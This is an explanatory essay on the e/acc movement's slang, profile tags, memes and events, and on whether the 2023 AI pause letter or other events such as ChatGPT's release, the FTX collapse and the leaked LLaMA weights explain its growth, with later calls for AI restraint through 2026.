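The University of Edinburgh's *OpenAI corporate chaos reveals the war between AI ‘doomers’ and ‘boomers’* criticizes the division into two camps as overly simplistic and possibly a distraction. Language Log quotes Emmett Shear, OpenAI's interim chief executive during the crisis, as saying that "EA and e/acc are mostly the same people". He may have meant that both groups move in the same Silicon Valley circles and expect AI to transform the world. If so, their disagreement is narrower than the insults suggest, and is mainly about whether developers and markets can correct AI's mistakes in time. People can disagree about that while agreeing about nuclear power, vaccines and economic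 growth.

Critics of accelerationism have insults too. "Boomer", which Edinburgh's headline paired with "doomer", revives the older cartoon. A City AM headline called techno-optimists a "cult", a word The Information had already used for e/acc in a headline. In 2023, Émile Torres and Timnit Gebru coined "TESCREAL", an acronym for seven overlapping philosophies that include transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism. Mathur (2026), in *P(doom)*, an opinion piece in a student newspaper, uses the term to argue that the rival camps in AI share assumptions that the public never agreed to. It can be as crude as "decel", since a reader who accepts it may stop asking what any particular effective altruist thinks. The newsletter writer Ed Zitron (2026) mocks accelerationists in the title of *Defective Accelerationism*. He thinks AI is a financial bubble, so someone can mock accelerationists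 without being a doomer in any sense.

### From slang to politics

Investors picked up the vocabulary along with e/acc itself. The venture capitalist Joe Lonsdale introduced a podcast episode about the movement by saying that Verdon had started it to counter "the degrowth and doomer movements", which he accused of sowing distrust of technology. Lonsdale was grouping people who fear AI with people who want a smaller economy, as Andreessen had done in his manifesto. But he did so in a friendly introduction, and evidently didn't expect his listeners to find the phrase controversial.

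By 2025 the words were familiar enough for satire. *Mountainhead*, an HBO film about four very rich friends, uses so much jargon that one reviewer compared it to a random generator of technology and finance terms, giving "decel" as the first example. The Christian blog Young Anabaptist Radicals explained both "doomers" and "decels" to viewers in its *Mountainhead Glossary and Further Reading* (2025), which adapted a reading list on AI that a magazine had published in spring 2024.

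Critics also turned "decel" on the movement's own allies. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* argued that accelerationists had damaged their own cause by supporting Donald Trump. According to Techmeme's summary, the main charges were that he had set off a brain drain and imposed tariffs that hurt technology companies. The article, whose argument is unrelated to AI safety, uses "decel" as e/acc defines it, for anyone who holds technology back, and applies it to a president whom e/acc's supporters had helped to elect.

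"Doomer" has gone further in politics. *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) reported that on 14 September 2026 Trump dismissed warnings about AI as part of a "sick conspiracy" and grouped them with the Russia investigation and climate change as hoaxes. "Doomerism" is Basu's word for what Trump himself called a "hoax". But Trump's adviser David Sacks had been talking about a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that included former Biden officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the latest warnings were a "psyop". Jezos had used the same word about decels three and a half years earlier. It is common internet slang, so Sacks needn't have got it from him, but the accusation is much the same.

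The targets had changed more than the accusation. In 2023 Jezos was mostly mocking Yudkowsky and his readers. By September 2026 "doomer", originally a word for people who had given up hope, also covered executives who were building AI as fast as they could. That month Trump attacked the heads of AI companies who had called for restraint and asked why they would want rules that could cripple their own businesses.

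Two days after Trump's posts, an X account linked to the Department of War published a picture of him with his fist raised over the Pentagon. The caption said the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described the post as part of an effort to cast effective altruists as the enemy. Instead of using "doomer" or "decel", the caption named the movement that e/acc's founders had set out to troll in 2022.

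Basu wrote that Trump had been "an AI accelerationist from the start" because he opposed AI regulation, but 404 Media had called him a decel because of his tariffs and the brain drain.

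## How did e/acc's memes and profile tags work?

E/acc's supporters called other people "doomers" and "decels" and identified themselves with a profile tag. The tag probably did more for the movement than any single joke because it took so little effort to use. None of the best-documented jokes and slogans mentions a pause, and several predate the letter.

### The tag

Users joined e/acc by adding its five-character tag to their display names on X. X shows the display name above every post, so users declared their allegiance whatever they were writing about. Strangers could search for the tag, or notice it in a reply and follow the person. Sometimes the tag was the whole post. When Andreessen posted "E/acc!" on the weekend after OpenAI's board fired Altman, Fortune read it as his way of saying "I told you so".

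According to Know Your Meme, accelerationists on Twitter had sorted themselves into "left/acc", "right/acc" and "u/acc" (for "unconditional") before e/acc existed. The name e/acc, which swarthy proposed in May 2022, followed that pattern, and anyone could make another tag by changing what came before the slash. Grimes's "aligned acceleration" became a/acc in March 2023, and Vitalik Buterin's d/acc followed in November.

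Supporters called variants of e/acc "forks", the programmers' word for a copy of a project that is developed separately. On 7 September 2023 an X user called tekbog posted, "are you Beff Jezos? name 10 e/acc forks". The post made fun of e/acc supporters who collected labels, and it resembles the way music snobs challenge someone wearing a band's T-shirt to name its songs.

Another X user called the tags "pronouns for tech people", and a third compared them to "Tumblr girls playing with new genders". Santiago Cortés, who quoted both, thought the Tumblr girls had the more radical project. The comparison with pronouns is a good one because people put them in the same part of a profile, for some of the same reasons. Tucker and Jones (2023) found that Twitter users who listed pronouns in their biographies had an unusually high share of friends and followers who did the same. This may be because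 the label helps like-minded people find each other, or because friends copy one another. Nobody seems to have run the same test on the e/acc tag.

Ruby Justice Thelot, who teaches design and media theory, compared the e/acc tag to listing your university in your bio. Thelot thought people wanted to feel proud of their work and part of something larger, and that e/acc also gave them "a common enemy". Citation Needed called both e/acc and effective altruism an easy way to pose as a "deep-thinking do-gooder". Daniel Bashir, the engineer who had watched the tag spread, wondered why people couldn't have opinions without turning them into labels.

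### Jokes and slogans

Some of e/acc's popular jokes had little to do with AI. On 30 January 2023 a user called Chris posted a cartoon video about energy, describing it as an "E/acc shitpost". The caption contrasts "Nooooo we must reduce our energy consumption or we'll all die" with "WEEEE". It follows a familiar meme format in which a weeping scold, here an environmentalist, loses to someone having fun.

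The joke from 10 March about an impressionable engineer mocked both sides. A user called willy nilly adapted it from a speech in the film *Good Will Hunting*, in which the hero humiliates a student who repeats whatever he has just read. In the joke, a junior programmer has picked up his fear of AI from LessWrong and will keep it until the following week, when he reads some e/acc tweets and starts predicting utopia.

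A banner at the San Francisco party of 6 November 2023 read "Accelerate or Die". Neither Roose nor Dodds's *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future* says who wrote it, but Jezos had used similar language. Dodds quotes him as writing that "Acceleration or death are the only two options", and The New Atlantis quotes "degrowth is death". The either-or form predates the letter. In the March 2023 Space with Grimes, transcribed by diyhpl.us, she complained about a recent tweet that offered a choice between acceleration and Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. She said many people had panicked and sent it to her.

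The argument behind the slogan, in Dodds's summary of e/acc's theorists, is that delaying or controlling technology would confine humanity to one fragile planet until it died out. But that danger plays out over thousands or millions of years, so it gives no reason to object to a six-month delay. To object to that, supporters need the separate claim that temporary halts tend to become permanent.

The "Come and Take It" sign at the same party was closer to a response to the letter. In 1835 settlers in Gonzales, Texas, flew a flag with those words and a picture of a cannon that Mexican troops wanted back. American gun owners have since replaced the cannon with a rifle, and e/acc's version replaced it with a diagram of a neural network. The slogan was a taunt aimed at anyone who might confiscate AI. Verdon made the same comparison with guns in February 2024, when he told listeners that nobody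 should have to register a GPU "like it's a gun".

The sign fits Yudkowsky's plan to shut down GPU clusters better than it fits the Future of Life Institute's letter, though, because a pause in training wouldn't take away any existing model. The sign's date is also uncertain, since Know Your Meme's entry includes an undated image with the same words that could be older than the letter.

E/acc also had a symbol that attacked nobody, a stylised exponential curve, which starts almost flat and then climbs ever more steeply. Dodds describes it on hoodies sold in an online shop but doesn't name a designer. A user called Andrej had made an earlier symbol, a joke flag, in June 2022. It was red, with one big star for the singularity and four small ones for technology, the market, alignment and "poasting", or posting too much online. The design sounds like the Chinese flag. This joke from e/acc's first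 weeks counted alignment among the movement's virtues.

### Jokes about being replaced

Critics often joked that e/acc's supporters looked forward to their own replacement. In October 2022 a user called Daniel wrote that a supporter he had met wanted to end up "letting the robots win and murder us and explore the galaxy without us", and called this a "severely cucked ideology". "Cuck", from "cuckold", is an internet insult for a man who gladly gives up what is his. Know Your Meme reproduces an undated, uncredited comic that makes the same joke. A character called "E/ACC" introduces his partner, labelled "FUTURE", and then her lover, "AGI".

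The joke is crude but has some basis. Jezos told Grimes that e/acc was "substrate agnostic", meaning that it makes no difference whether minds run on brains or on chips. Peter S. Park, an AI researcher who directs a safety advocacy group, told Roose that the ideology was "inspired by replacing humanity with AI". Rohan Pandey, an AI engineer who supports e/acc, told Dodds that such a change would be evolution, not extinction. He and Park disagree about what to call the outcome. But the joke doesn't apply to a supporter who only wants fewer regulations.

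AI safety had memes too, and Jezos disliked the best-known one, which shows a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories, holding up a small smiling mask. The monster stands for the model after its initial training, and the mask for the further training that makes it polite. Jezos objected that GPT is a representation of humanity. "If you think GPT is a monster, then you think humans are a monster", he said. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a system can learn to predict what people write without having their motives. Grimes replied that the person who made the image was very optimistic.

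### Verdon's theory of memes

The biologist Richard Dawkins coined "meme" in 1976 for an idea that spreads from mind to mind roughly as a gene spreads through a population. Verdon uses the word in this broad sense. In AlphaGrowth's transcript from February 2024, he argued that culture affects which technologies people buy and vote for, and therefore which ones companies produce, so memes are "upstream of capital and technology". He said that engineers who ignore culture leave other people to shape it, and compared this to a supply chain attack, in which a hacker tampers with a component before it reaches its target. He concluded that anyone who wants a better future has to design a culture and make it viral. He said he did this as a "memetic warlord" in his breaks and at night.

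Verdon said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that algorithms determine what information people see, so he and his friends had been engineering messages with "high memetic fitness". "You get rewarded for polarization," he said. He admitted that e/acc was trying to polarise the technology industry, but said the aim was for the two sides to talk and find the best balance between them.

Verdon's explanation is that his Jezos persona was intense because X's ranking favoured intensity. That is plausible, but it is also convenient for him to believe, since it partly blames the algorithm for what he chose to write. He gave no figures comparing how his milder and angrier posts performed.

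Bayeslord drew a more careful line between persuasion and manipulation. He told Grimes that there was a "massive difference" between wording a belief so that it spreads and choosing messages because they spread, and said that he and Jezos had done only the first. Grimes pointed out that their fans might read everything, while the wider public would see only the most viral tweet of the day. Other users and the platform's ranking determined which posts went viral, so even if the founders believed every word they wrote, strangers probably wouldn't see the calmer posts about alignment.

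Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Dodds that the OpenAI crisis had shown that competition drives the major events in AI and that other ideologies "don't really matter that much". He saw e/acc as "a balm" for highly paid researchers who were automating other people's jobs and wanted to feel like heroes. If he is right, Verdon has cause and effect backwards, and the memes spread because people who were going to build AI anyway found them flattering. Amjad Masad's experience could support either view. He told Grimes that people kept replying to his posts with "oh that's e/acc", and that when he read the founders' writing, it explained the world in ways he already understood.

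### Hyperstition

Verdon's other important idea, "hyperstition", comes from Nick Land and the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) explains the word as a blend of "hype" and "superstition". Land wrote in 2015 that superstitions are merely false beliefs, whereas hyperstitions "function causally to bring about their own reality". His example was the economy, where confidence has real effects. If enough investors expect a technology to succeed, they fund it, engineers work on it, and it becomes more likely to succeed.

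The research unit mixed this with the occult, and its definition ends with a "call to the Old Ones", the monstrous gods of Lovecraft's fiction. Shanahan and Singler connect it to the "meme magic" of 2016, when some of Donald Trump's supporters half-jokingly claimed that pictures of a cartoon frog were helping him win. They quote Egil Asprem, a scholar of esoteric movements, who thinks the tactics were ordinary information warfare beneath a "veneer of supernaturalism".

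Verdon kept the idea of hyperstition but mostly dropped the demons. He told Fridman that the pessimism he noticed around the start of 2022 was hyperstitious, and that optimism works the same way if people also believe they can do something about the future. He said e/acc's goal was for the whole system of people, technology, capital and memes "to become self-aware and to hyperstitiously engineer its own growth". On this view, ridiculing Yudkowsky served a practical purpose, because every reader who gave up hope made the future slightly worse.

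This is reasonable when an outcome depends on effort and investment. A country where nobody expects fusion power to work won't build many fusion reactors. The idea is much weaker when the outcome depends on a physical fact. Jezos gave Grimes an example of this, seemingly without noticing the problem. He said that before the first atomic bomb test, scientists had wondered whether the explosion might set fire to the sky, and "They did the math". Their optimism had no effect on whether the atmosphere would burn. Whether an advanced AI will follow its makers' intentions may also depend on facts that optimism can't change. If so, optimism could even do harm by persuading people not to investigate the risk.

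A warning can also prevent what it predicts if people act on it. Grimes had used the idea against e/acc itself, saying the regulation she feared could be a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

### Irony as protection

According to Verdon, humour helped e/acc grow without attracting much opposition. He told Fridman that the founders had "camouflaged" serious ideas in jokes, which put off status-conscious people, since "It's very hard to argue with a cartoon frog". He called the tone "meta-irony", which he said leaves people unsure whether the speaker is serious.

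Bayeslord opened the Space with Grimes by jokingly offering timeshares in the singularity and promising that everything would run on "the shrimp hypernetwork". The "thermodynamic god" is less clearly a joke. Supporters use the phrase for what they see as the universe's tendency to favour forms of life that consume more energy. Verdon told Fridman that e/acc had no ceremonies or robes, but according to Dodds he also regards it as a "meta-religion". Pandey told Dodds, apparently in earnest, that AI builders serve "the fundamental thermodynamic will of the universe". Because at least a few members believe in the thermodynamic god, critics who laugh it off miss something, but those who attack it can look humourless.

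Forks also protected the movement. Verdon said he wanted many variants so that it would be "very hard to pinpoint and stop". When Fridman asked whether e/acc was a cult, he answered that cults don't let members leave and start competitors. That is a fair reply, but the freedom to start variants also means that no supporter has to defend any particular claim. Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, told Dodds that for him e/acc was about solving problems "here and now", and he worried about AI taking clerical jobs in Pakistan and Indonesia. Davidov and Pandey used the same label for beliefs with little in common.

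The ambiguity sometimes hurt the founders too. The New Atlantis, which is broadly sympathetic, wrote that they could let their love of memes "overshadow their substance". It quotes bayeslord's demand that people stop tweeting that e/acc opposed work on alignment. It isn't very surprising that people believed this, since the jokes reached far more people than the clarifications.

By November 2023 some supporters had stopped joking. Eight hours after OpenAI fired Altman, Christian Lewis, a young AI entrepreneur, wrote, "We really are at war now," and called the dismissal a "doomer terrorist opening salvo".

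### Parties and hackathons

Malcolm Collins, a leader of the movement to raise birth rates, looked for allies in e/acc and told Dodds that it didn't seem to have conferences, meetings or foundations. It had no foundations, but there were plenty of meetings by the end of 2023.

On the weekend of 4 and 5 November, programmers gathered at Fort Mason in San Francisco for a hackathon organised by the nonprofit Accelerate SF. SFist (2023), a local news site, reported more than a hundred attendees, while one participant claimed "300+ e/acc engineers" on X, though some of those present may not have identified with e/acc. The mayor, London Breed, asked the engineers to use language models to find outdated city policies, and the city attorney was one of the judges. The winning team built an AI telephone line for reporting problems such as uncollected rubbish. Second place went to a tool that checked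 whether a homeowner could add another dwelling to a property. Neither project was related to AI safety, and both would have been legal during a pause.

The party was on the Monday night at a club called 1015 Folsom, according to MusicTech's *Grimes performs at event calling for looser AI rules*. The Fader's *Grimes DJs at a “Keep AI open” party* (2023) describes it as the "unofficial official" afterparty for OpenAI's developer conference. "Keep AI Open" was a pointed slogan for the occasion because OpenAI had not released GPT-4's weights. Roose saw anime on the screens and a start-up's fliers announcing that "the messenger to the gods" was available. Grimes, the DJ, told the crowd that she disagreed with the party's sentiment and that people needed to find safer ways to handle AI. According to Dodds, she had wanted to play in "enemy territory" to encourage a healthy discussion.

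Verdon's company, Extropic, was one of the sponsors. Forbes didn't identify him as Jezos until more than three weeks later, so most guests couldn't have known that e/acc's best-known advocate was helping to pay for the evening.

The format soon spread to London, where supporters held a hackathon on 27 January 2024. The event page, Effective Accelerationism's *E/acc Hackathon*, calls it the movement's biggest and lists 214 attendees. The advertised $200,000 in prizes consisted of credits for Amazon's cloud computing service, split between the top two teams, and the winners also got a brain scan. The judges included a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The only requirement was to "just build something cool", and entrants could work on anything from software to biotechnology.

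## How much of the growth can be credited to the letter?

E/acc had a name, a set of principles and a list of enemies ten months before the pause letter came out, so the letter did not start the movement. It may have made the movement grow faster, but the evidence is thin, and other events in the same months could explain the growth at least as well. The evidence better supports the more modest claim that, once people had heard of e/acc, the letter became a convenient way to explain what it was against. Journalists seem to have used the letter that way more than e/acc's supporters did.

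### What a catalyst should have left behind

If the letter sped up e/acc's growth, the number of e/acc posts and followers should have risen sharply in April 2023. Some people who joined that spring should say they joined because of the letter, and e/acc's own essays and jokes should refer to it.

There is no sign that e/acc's growth jumped after the letter, but the record is poor. Nobody published a follower count for Beff Jezos until December. The closest evidence of a rise in April is Know Your Meme's entry on e/acc, which its editors wrote in about that month. The latest post they gave figures for dates from 10 March, so Grimes may have caught their attention before the letter did. General news outlets started explaining e/acc in late July. That four-month delay doesn't rule the letter out, because ideas can take a while to spread, but events in May, June and July could also explain the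 coverage.

Someone with access to X's archive could answer this much better by counting the posts containing "e/acc" on each day from February to June 2023, then doing the same for a general term such as "GPT-4". If both counts rose together from 14 March, when OpenAI launched GPT-4, the general excitement about AI would be enough to explain the growth. If the e/acc count grew faster in the days after 29 March, the letter would be an obvious possible cause. Even then, nobody could separate its effect from that of Yudkowsky's essay in *TIME*, which came out within a day of it.

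The few supporters who have explained why they joined don't mention the letter. Rohan Pandey, the AI engineer, told Dodds that he came across e/acc in May or June 2023 and liked its ethical system, which matched what he was already trying to maximise. Nick Davidov, the venture capitalist, said e/acc meant that "progress can only be cured by more progress". One self-described supporter in *What is up with e/acc*, a 2026 LessWrong discussion, credits Beff Jezos.

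These accounts come from only three people, who may not have been asked about the letter. People can also be wrong about how an idea reached them. Pandey may have joined for the ethics but heard of e/acc only because the dispute over a pause had started arguments on Twitter about how fast AI should develop. His dates fit that explanation, but they fit the Senate hearing, the extinction statement and Andreessen's June essay even better.

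E/acc's best-documented jokes and slogans don't refer to the letter either. When Verdon discussed slowing AI down on the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023, his example was the attempt to remove Sam Altman. "We almost lost OpenAI to this ideology," he said. Fridman then asked him about a newer text, a paper on managing AI risks by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, and read out four of its proposals:

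- Labs should give independent auditors access.
- Companies and governments should spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety.
- Companies should adopt safety measures when they find dangerous capabilities in a model.
- Technology companies should be liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented.

Verdon thought the budget share was arbitrary. But he expected auditing firms to appear anyway because customers would want proof of reliability, and he agreed that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. The pause letter had also asked for audits and liability, so he agreed with it more than his posts would suggest. He objected to governments and large companies getting close enough to form an "AI cartel".

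Musk's signature may have made the letter an awkward target for e/acc supporters. Jezos had praised Musk earlier that March, and Business Insider's *E/acc is Silicon Valley's response to all your negativity* (2024) observed that e/acc took some of its philosophy and attitudes from him, though Musk told the movement's fans to be careful "with this stuff". Supporters could attack Yudkowsky and effective altruists without attacking someone they admired. This is a guess, but it would help explain why such a famous letter appears so little in their jokes.

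Outside the movement, TechCrunch explained "decels" by pointing to the letter's signatories, and The New Atlantis began its account of AI's "moment of self-doubt" with the letter. Later mentions of a pause are not necessarily evidence of the letter's influence, because the idea outlived the letter and speakers may be referring to other calls for a pause. Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded the campaign group PauseAI in May 2023, and its members were soon protesting outside AI companies and summits. In the LessWrong discussion, a commenter who sorts e/acc into camps writes that the camp around Jezos sees worrying similarities between "the Pause AI/deAcc movement" and the campaigners against nuclear power. Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a 2026 interview with Verdon, ends with a chapter called "Pause Debate and Rapid Fire".

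### What else was happening

Likes on e/acc's jokes had already risen sharply between mid-October 2022 and the end of January 2023, two months before the letter. In that period, Musk bought Twitter, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed and OpenAI released ChatGPT, all within five weeks. Likes on a handful of posts can't show which of these events mattered most.

| Date | Event | How it could have helped e/acc |
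|---|---|---|
| 27 October 2022 | Musk takes over Twitter | Rewards for polarising accounts |
| 11 November 2022 | FTX files for bankruptcy | Damage to effective altruism's reputation |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | A mass audience for arguments about AI |
| Early March 2023 | Meta's LLaMA weights leak | A practical cause: models anyone can run |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI launches GPT-4 | More excitement, and more alarm |
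| 29 March 2023 | The pause letter and Yudkowsky's essay | Named opponents with a clear demand |
| 16 May 2023 | Altman testifies in the Senate | Fear of rules that favour large companies |
| 30 May 2023 | The extinction statement | The same fear, with lab leaders' signatures |
| 6 June 2023 | Andreessen's first AI essay | A famous ally |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden's executive order on AI | Actual federal rules to oppose |
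| 17 November 2023 | OpenAI's board fires Altman | Worldwide press coverage |

ChatGPT probably contributed the most to e/acc's growth. According to Dodds, worry about AI became inescapable in the industry after ChatGPT's launch, and the quality of its output led many developers to raise their estimates of the chance that AI would destroy humanity. Roose called e/acc one of the "splinter groups" to emerge from that year's AI boom. If ChatGPT frightened some people into signing the letter and excited others into joining e/acc, both would have become prominent at about the same time even if neither had affected the other.

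But ChatGPT's popularity doesn't explain why an enthusiast would want a label, since plenty of people used it happily without putting one in their profiles. People are more likely to join a side when they can see another side, and the letter's list of signatories would have given newcomers one of their first clear views of it. This is the best argument for giving the letter some credit, though the extinction statement also had a list of names.

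Jezos's charge that the largest AI companies were using fear to shut out competitors fits the events of May better than it fits the letter. The letter asked those companies to stop their most valuable work, and they ignored it. Anyone already suspicious of the labs would have found Altman's Senate testimony and the lab leaders' signatures on the extinction statement that month much more incriminating.

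Biden's executive order, which required developers of the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government, came two weeks after Andreessen's manifesto, too late to explain e/acc's initial growth. It may have drawn more people to the "Keep AI Open" party a week later, but it probably mattered more to the political campaign that followed. When Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz explained on a podcast in July 2024 why they were backing Donald Trump, they complained about the Biden administration's policies on AI, cryptocurrency and antitrust. Masnick (2026), in *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI*, thinks their real grievance was lack of access, since they spent much of the podcast complaining that Biden and the head of the financial regulator hadn't met with them.

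The leaked LLaMA weights gave e/acc a practical cause. Once programmers could run such a model on a laptop, they could imagine a government taking away something they used. Verdon told Fridman that open models should never trail far behind the leading companies' models, so that no single company could dominate the market. Business Insider reported that in January 2024 Andreessen accused the AI safety movement of "astroturf", or faking grassroots support, to get open models banned. The commenter who sorted e/acc into camps thought the camp defending open and decentralised AI was larger than the one around Jezos. The leak came almost four weeks before the pause letter, and the dispute over open models lasted long after the letter had left the news, so the dispute can explain steady recruitment, which one week of headlines can't.

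The fall of FTX also helped. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was effective altruism's most famous donor until his downfall, and a jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023. Citation Needed observes that people outside Silicon Valley first heard of effective altruism during his rise and fall, and that "effective accelerationism" began to enter the mainstream only with the upheaval at OpenAI. A parody works better when the audience knows the original and has come to dislike it. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety told Dodds that he saw e/acc as a response to effective altruists' "moral judgemental-ness", and people are less willing to accept moral judgement from a movement whose most famous donor committed fraud. But the founders chose their name in the spring of 2022 because effective altruism was popular, so the scandal can only have made an existing parody more effective.

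Andreessen's motives are harder to determine than his reach. 404 Media thought the "emerging battle lines" over AI explained the timing of his manifesto. A later 404 Media article described him as "only formalizing and articulating" a view already held by executives and people joking on Twitter. The letter could have helped create those divisions, but it can't have given him his opinions, because he had explained them to the founders in the Space on 3 March, before the letter was published.

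Twitter changed during these months. Under Musk it sold verification badges, ranked paying users' replies higher and, from July 2023, gave popular subscribers a share of its advertising revenue. *The slow death of the accelerationist*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, describes people on the far right of the e/acc crowd enjoying "both the attention and money" that came from the payments. The post is vague about dates, and seems to put the unmasking of Beff Jezos after the summer of 2024, although Forbes identified him in December 2023. Still, the payments began in the same month that outsiders started to notice e/acc.

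A platform that rewards quarrels can make a small faction look large. In *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant says that a "smallish group" of e/acc supporters strongly influences Twitter's debate over extinction from AI. But doomers had the same incentives, so changes at Twitter better explain why the argument intensified than why e/acc benefited from it.

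### The backlash against technology

Nadia Asparouhova's essay in The New Atlantis gives the best reason to doubt that the letter mattered much. She accepts that AI safety is one of e/acc's chief adversaries. But she writes that "these debates don't explain" why the movement suddenly became popular among a wider set of technologists, many of whom had nothing to do with AI. Her explanation begins about ten years earlier.

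Asparouhova writes that in the early 2010s, outsiders loved the technology industry and founders were used to winning. Founders had what the investor Peter Thiel called "indefinite optimism", meaning they believed the future would be better but had no particular plan for making it so. As a result, they missed signs of resentment, such as protests over commuter buses and rising rents in San Francisco. After the 2016 election, legislators partly blamed technology companies for Trump's victory, and people in the industry no longer knew how to be proud of their work.

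Asparouhova thinks e/acc came out of a wider search for answers, and calls it a "cultural mirror" of a mood that many groups of builders shared. The former Google employee Tristan Harris campaigned against the harms of social media. Others read Nick Land and the blogger Mencius Moldbug, who thought liberal democracy had become an all-powerful bureaucracy. In 2019 the economist Tyler Cowen and the Stripe co-founder Patrick Collison called for a new study of how progress happens. Garry Tan became deeply involved in San Francisco politics.

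There is a good deal of evidence that a professional grievance drew people to e/acc. Verdon had been talking about engineers' shame, and about making builders into heroes, before the letter came out. Daniel Bashir, the engineer who watched the tag spread, told Studio Dirt that the most committed supporters tied their identities strongly to being "builders" or founders. Asparouhova also cites a Twitter poll in which e/acc supporters split about evenly between left and right, as one would expect if they shared a grievance rather than a party. A commenter in *What is up with e/acc* disagrees, and attributes the movement to right-wing frustration with "moralizing woke politics". But that comment dates from 2026, after many accelerationists had allied themselves with Trump, while the poll, though unscientific, was taken when e/acc was growing.

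The best reply to Asparouhova is that, by her own account, the backlash began around 2016, but e/acc became popular in 2023. A long-standing grievance can explain why people were ready to join, but something else must have prompted them to join when they did.

Asparouhova's essay suggests how the letter might have contributed. She draws on the scholar Carlota Perez, who found that technological revolutions since the steam engine have followed a pattern. A breakthrough goes largely unnoticed while technologists build on it, then investors rush in, a bubble forms and bursts, and society works out how to live with the technology only after that. Technologists usually spend the early years promoting their work, but in AI some were calling for caution before anyone had shown much harm. Asparouhova says that effective accelerationists are reacting to this "anomalous behavior", and her first example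 of it is the pause letter.

A founder who sold accounting software and had never thought about AI alignment could have read the letter as one more demand that technologists be ashamed of themselves, this time from Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak. If so, the backlash and the letter both help explain the growth, since the backlash made people receptive to effective accelerationism and the letter gave them an occasion to embrace it.

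This reply better supports crediting something like the letter than crediting the letter itself. Asparouhova's next example is the extinction statement, and she dates the spread of cautious views to ChatGPT's success in late 2022. If the letter had prompted many founders to take an interest in e/acc, at least a few of them should have mentioned it since. Interviews with Tan, or with the co-founders of Notion and Intercom, could help show when their interest began and what they had just read.

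### Did later calls for restraint revive e/acc?

Prominent people have called for restraint several times since 2023. If such calls reliably strengthen accelerationism, e/acc should have revived after at least one of them.

The closest match to the pause letter is the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025. The Future of Life Institute was behind both, and each drew more than 30,000 signatures. The 2025 statement made a stronger demand. Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* quotes its call for a prohibition on superintelligence, "not lifted before" there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. In the institute's own polling, 64 per cent agreed with this and 5 per cent supported the status quo.

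Technology enthusiasts objected within days. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025) called the statement a futile attempt to halt "the march of technological progress". But e/acc did not come back. A few months later, *The slow death of the accelerationist* called the movement "for the most part, dead", said it was hardly mentioned on Twitter or the popular technology podcasts, and placed its last peak in the summer of 2024. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion called e/acc "a brief meme, which died", and said as evidence that the large London meetups had stopped, though smaller ones continued under other names.

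The post that started that discussion, *What is up with e/acc* by the AI researcher Katja Grace, writing as worldspiritsockpuppet, was even more dismissive. Grace suspected that the movement "barely exists". She thought it survived in the minds of people it annoyed, in the work of journalists who needed an opponent for AI safety, and among trolls who enjoyed playing the villain. A recent documentary had given Jezos perhaps the most screen time of all its optimists. Many of Grace's readers worry about AI and may be too quick to declare an opposing movement dead. The supporter who credited Jezos replied that there were still quite a lot of e/acc people on X, though they didn't always use the name.

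*Pacing the Frontier*, the AI employees' letter of July 2026, is a weaker test because it asked for tools to slow AI research rather than a pause. Its signers also included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, who would be hard to portray as enemies of building AI.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further on 12 September 2026, when he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. The researcher Jacob Coxon had just left the industry, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". According to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*, Altman and Musk quickly agreed with Amodei. Only days earlier, Musk had dismissed an Anthropic researcher's warning about extinction as a "psy op", according to *阿莫迪的响指* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

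Amodei was not reviving the 2023 call for a pause. According to 凤凰网, he thought it had made no sense at the time because the models of 2023 could barely act as agents, and he compared doing alignment research on them to studying human psychology in bacteria. In a second essay, published at the end of November, he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants a pause as soon as possible and thinks Amodei's plan doesn't go far enough.

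Amodei's September essay drew plenty of hostility, but little of it came from people calling themselves e/acc. Trump blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the risks. *Hey Dario* (2026), an editorial in the conservative newspaper Washington Free Beacon, called Amodei an "effective altruist" and perhaps the most annoying chief executive in the country. Politicians and editors could now attack effective altruists without mentioning e/acc.

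Other critics had different complaints. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the company winning that race help set the rules. There was also an accelerationist argument on Amodei's side, which Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, summed up as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapting a soldiers' saying about how haste causes mistakes.

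So a prominent call for restraint is not enough to make e/acc grow. This is evidence against the idea that the 2023 letter made e/acc grow simply by provoking people who dislike being told to slow down. The letter may still have contributed in 2023, when e/acc was new and its supporters saw themselves as outsiders. By late 2025, Nonzero's *Is Marc Andreessen just flat-out dumb?* described American AI policy as "in the hands of accelerationists", and they had much less need for a rebel label. One reader of *The slow death of the accelerationist* similarly argued that a philosophy like e/acc would "naturally fade away once it won". The post itself argues that believing in AI stopped being a way to stand out once everyone agreed that AI mattered.

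The autumn of 2026 is also recent. The posts that declared e/acc dead came out before Amodei's essays, so they can't show how its remaining supporters responded to him. Verdon still gives interviews, but he would probably be invited whether or not anyone was joining. Counting e/acc tags on X before and after 12 September would be a better test, and doing that now would be much easier than reconstructing the counts for the spring of 2023.

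## Did e/acc define itself mainly against AI safety advocacy?

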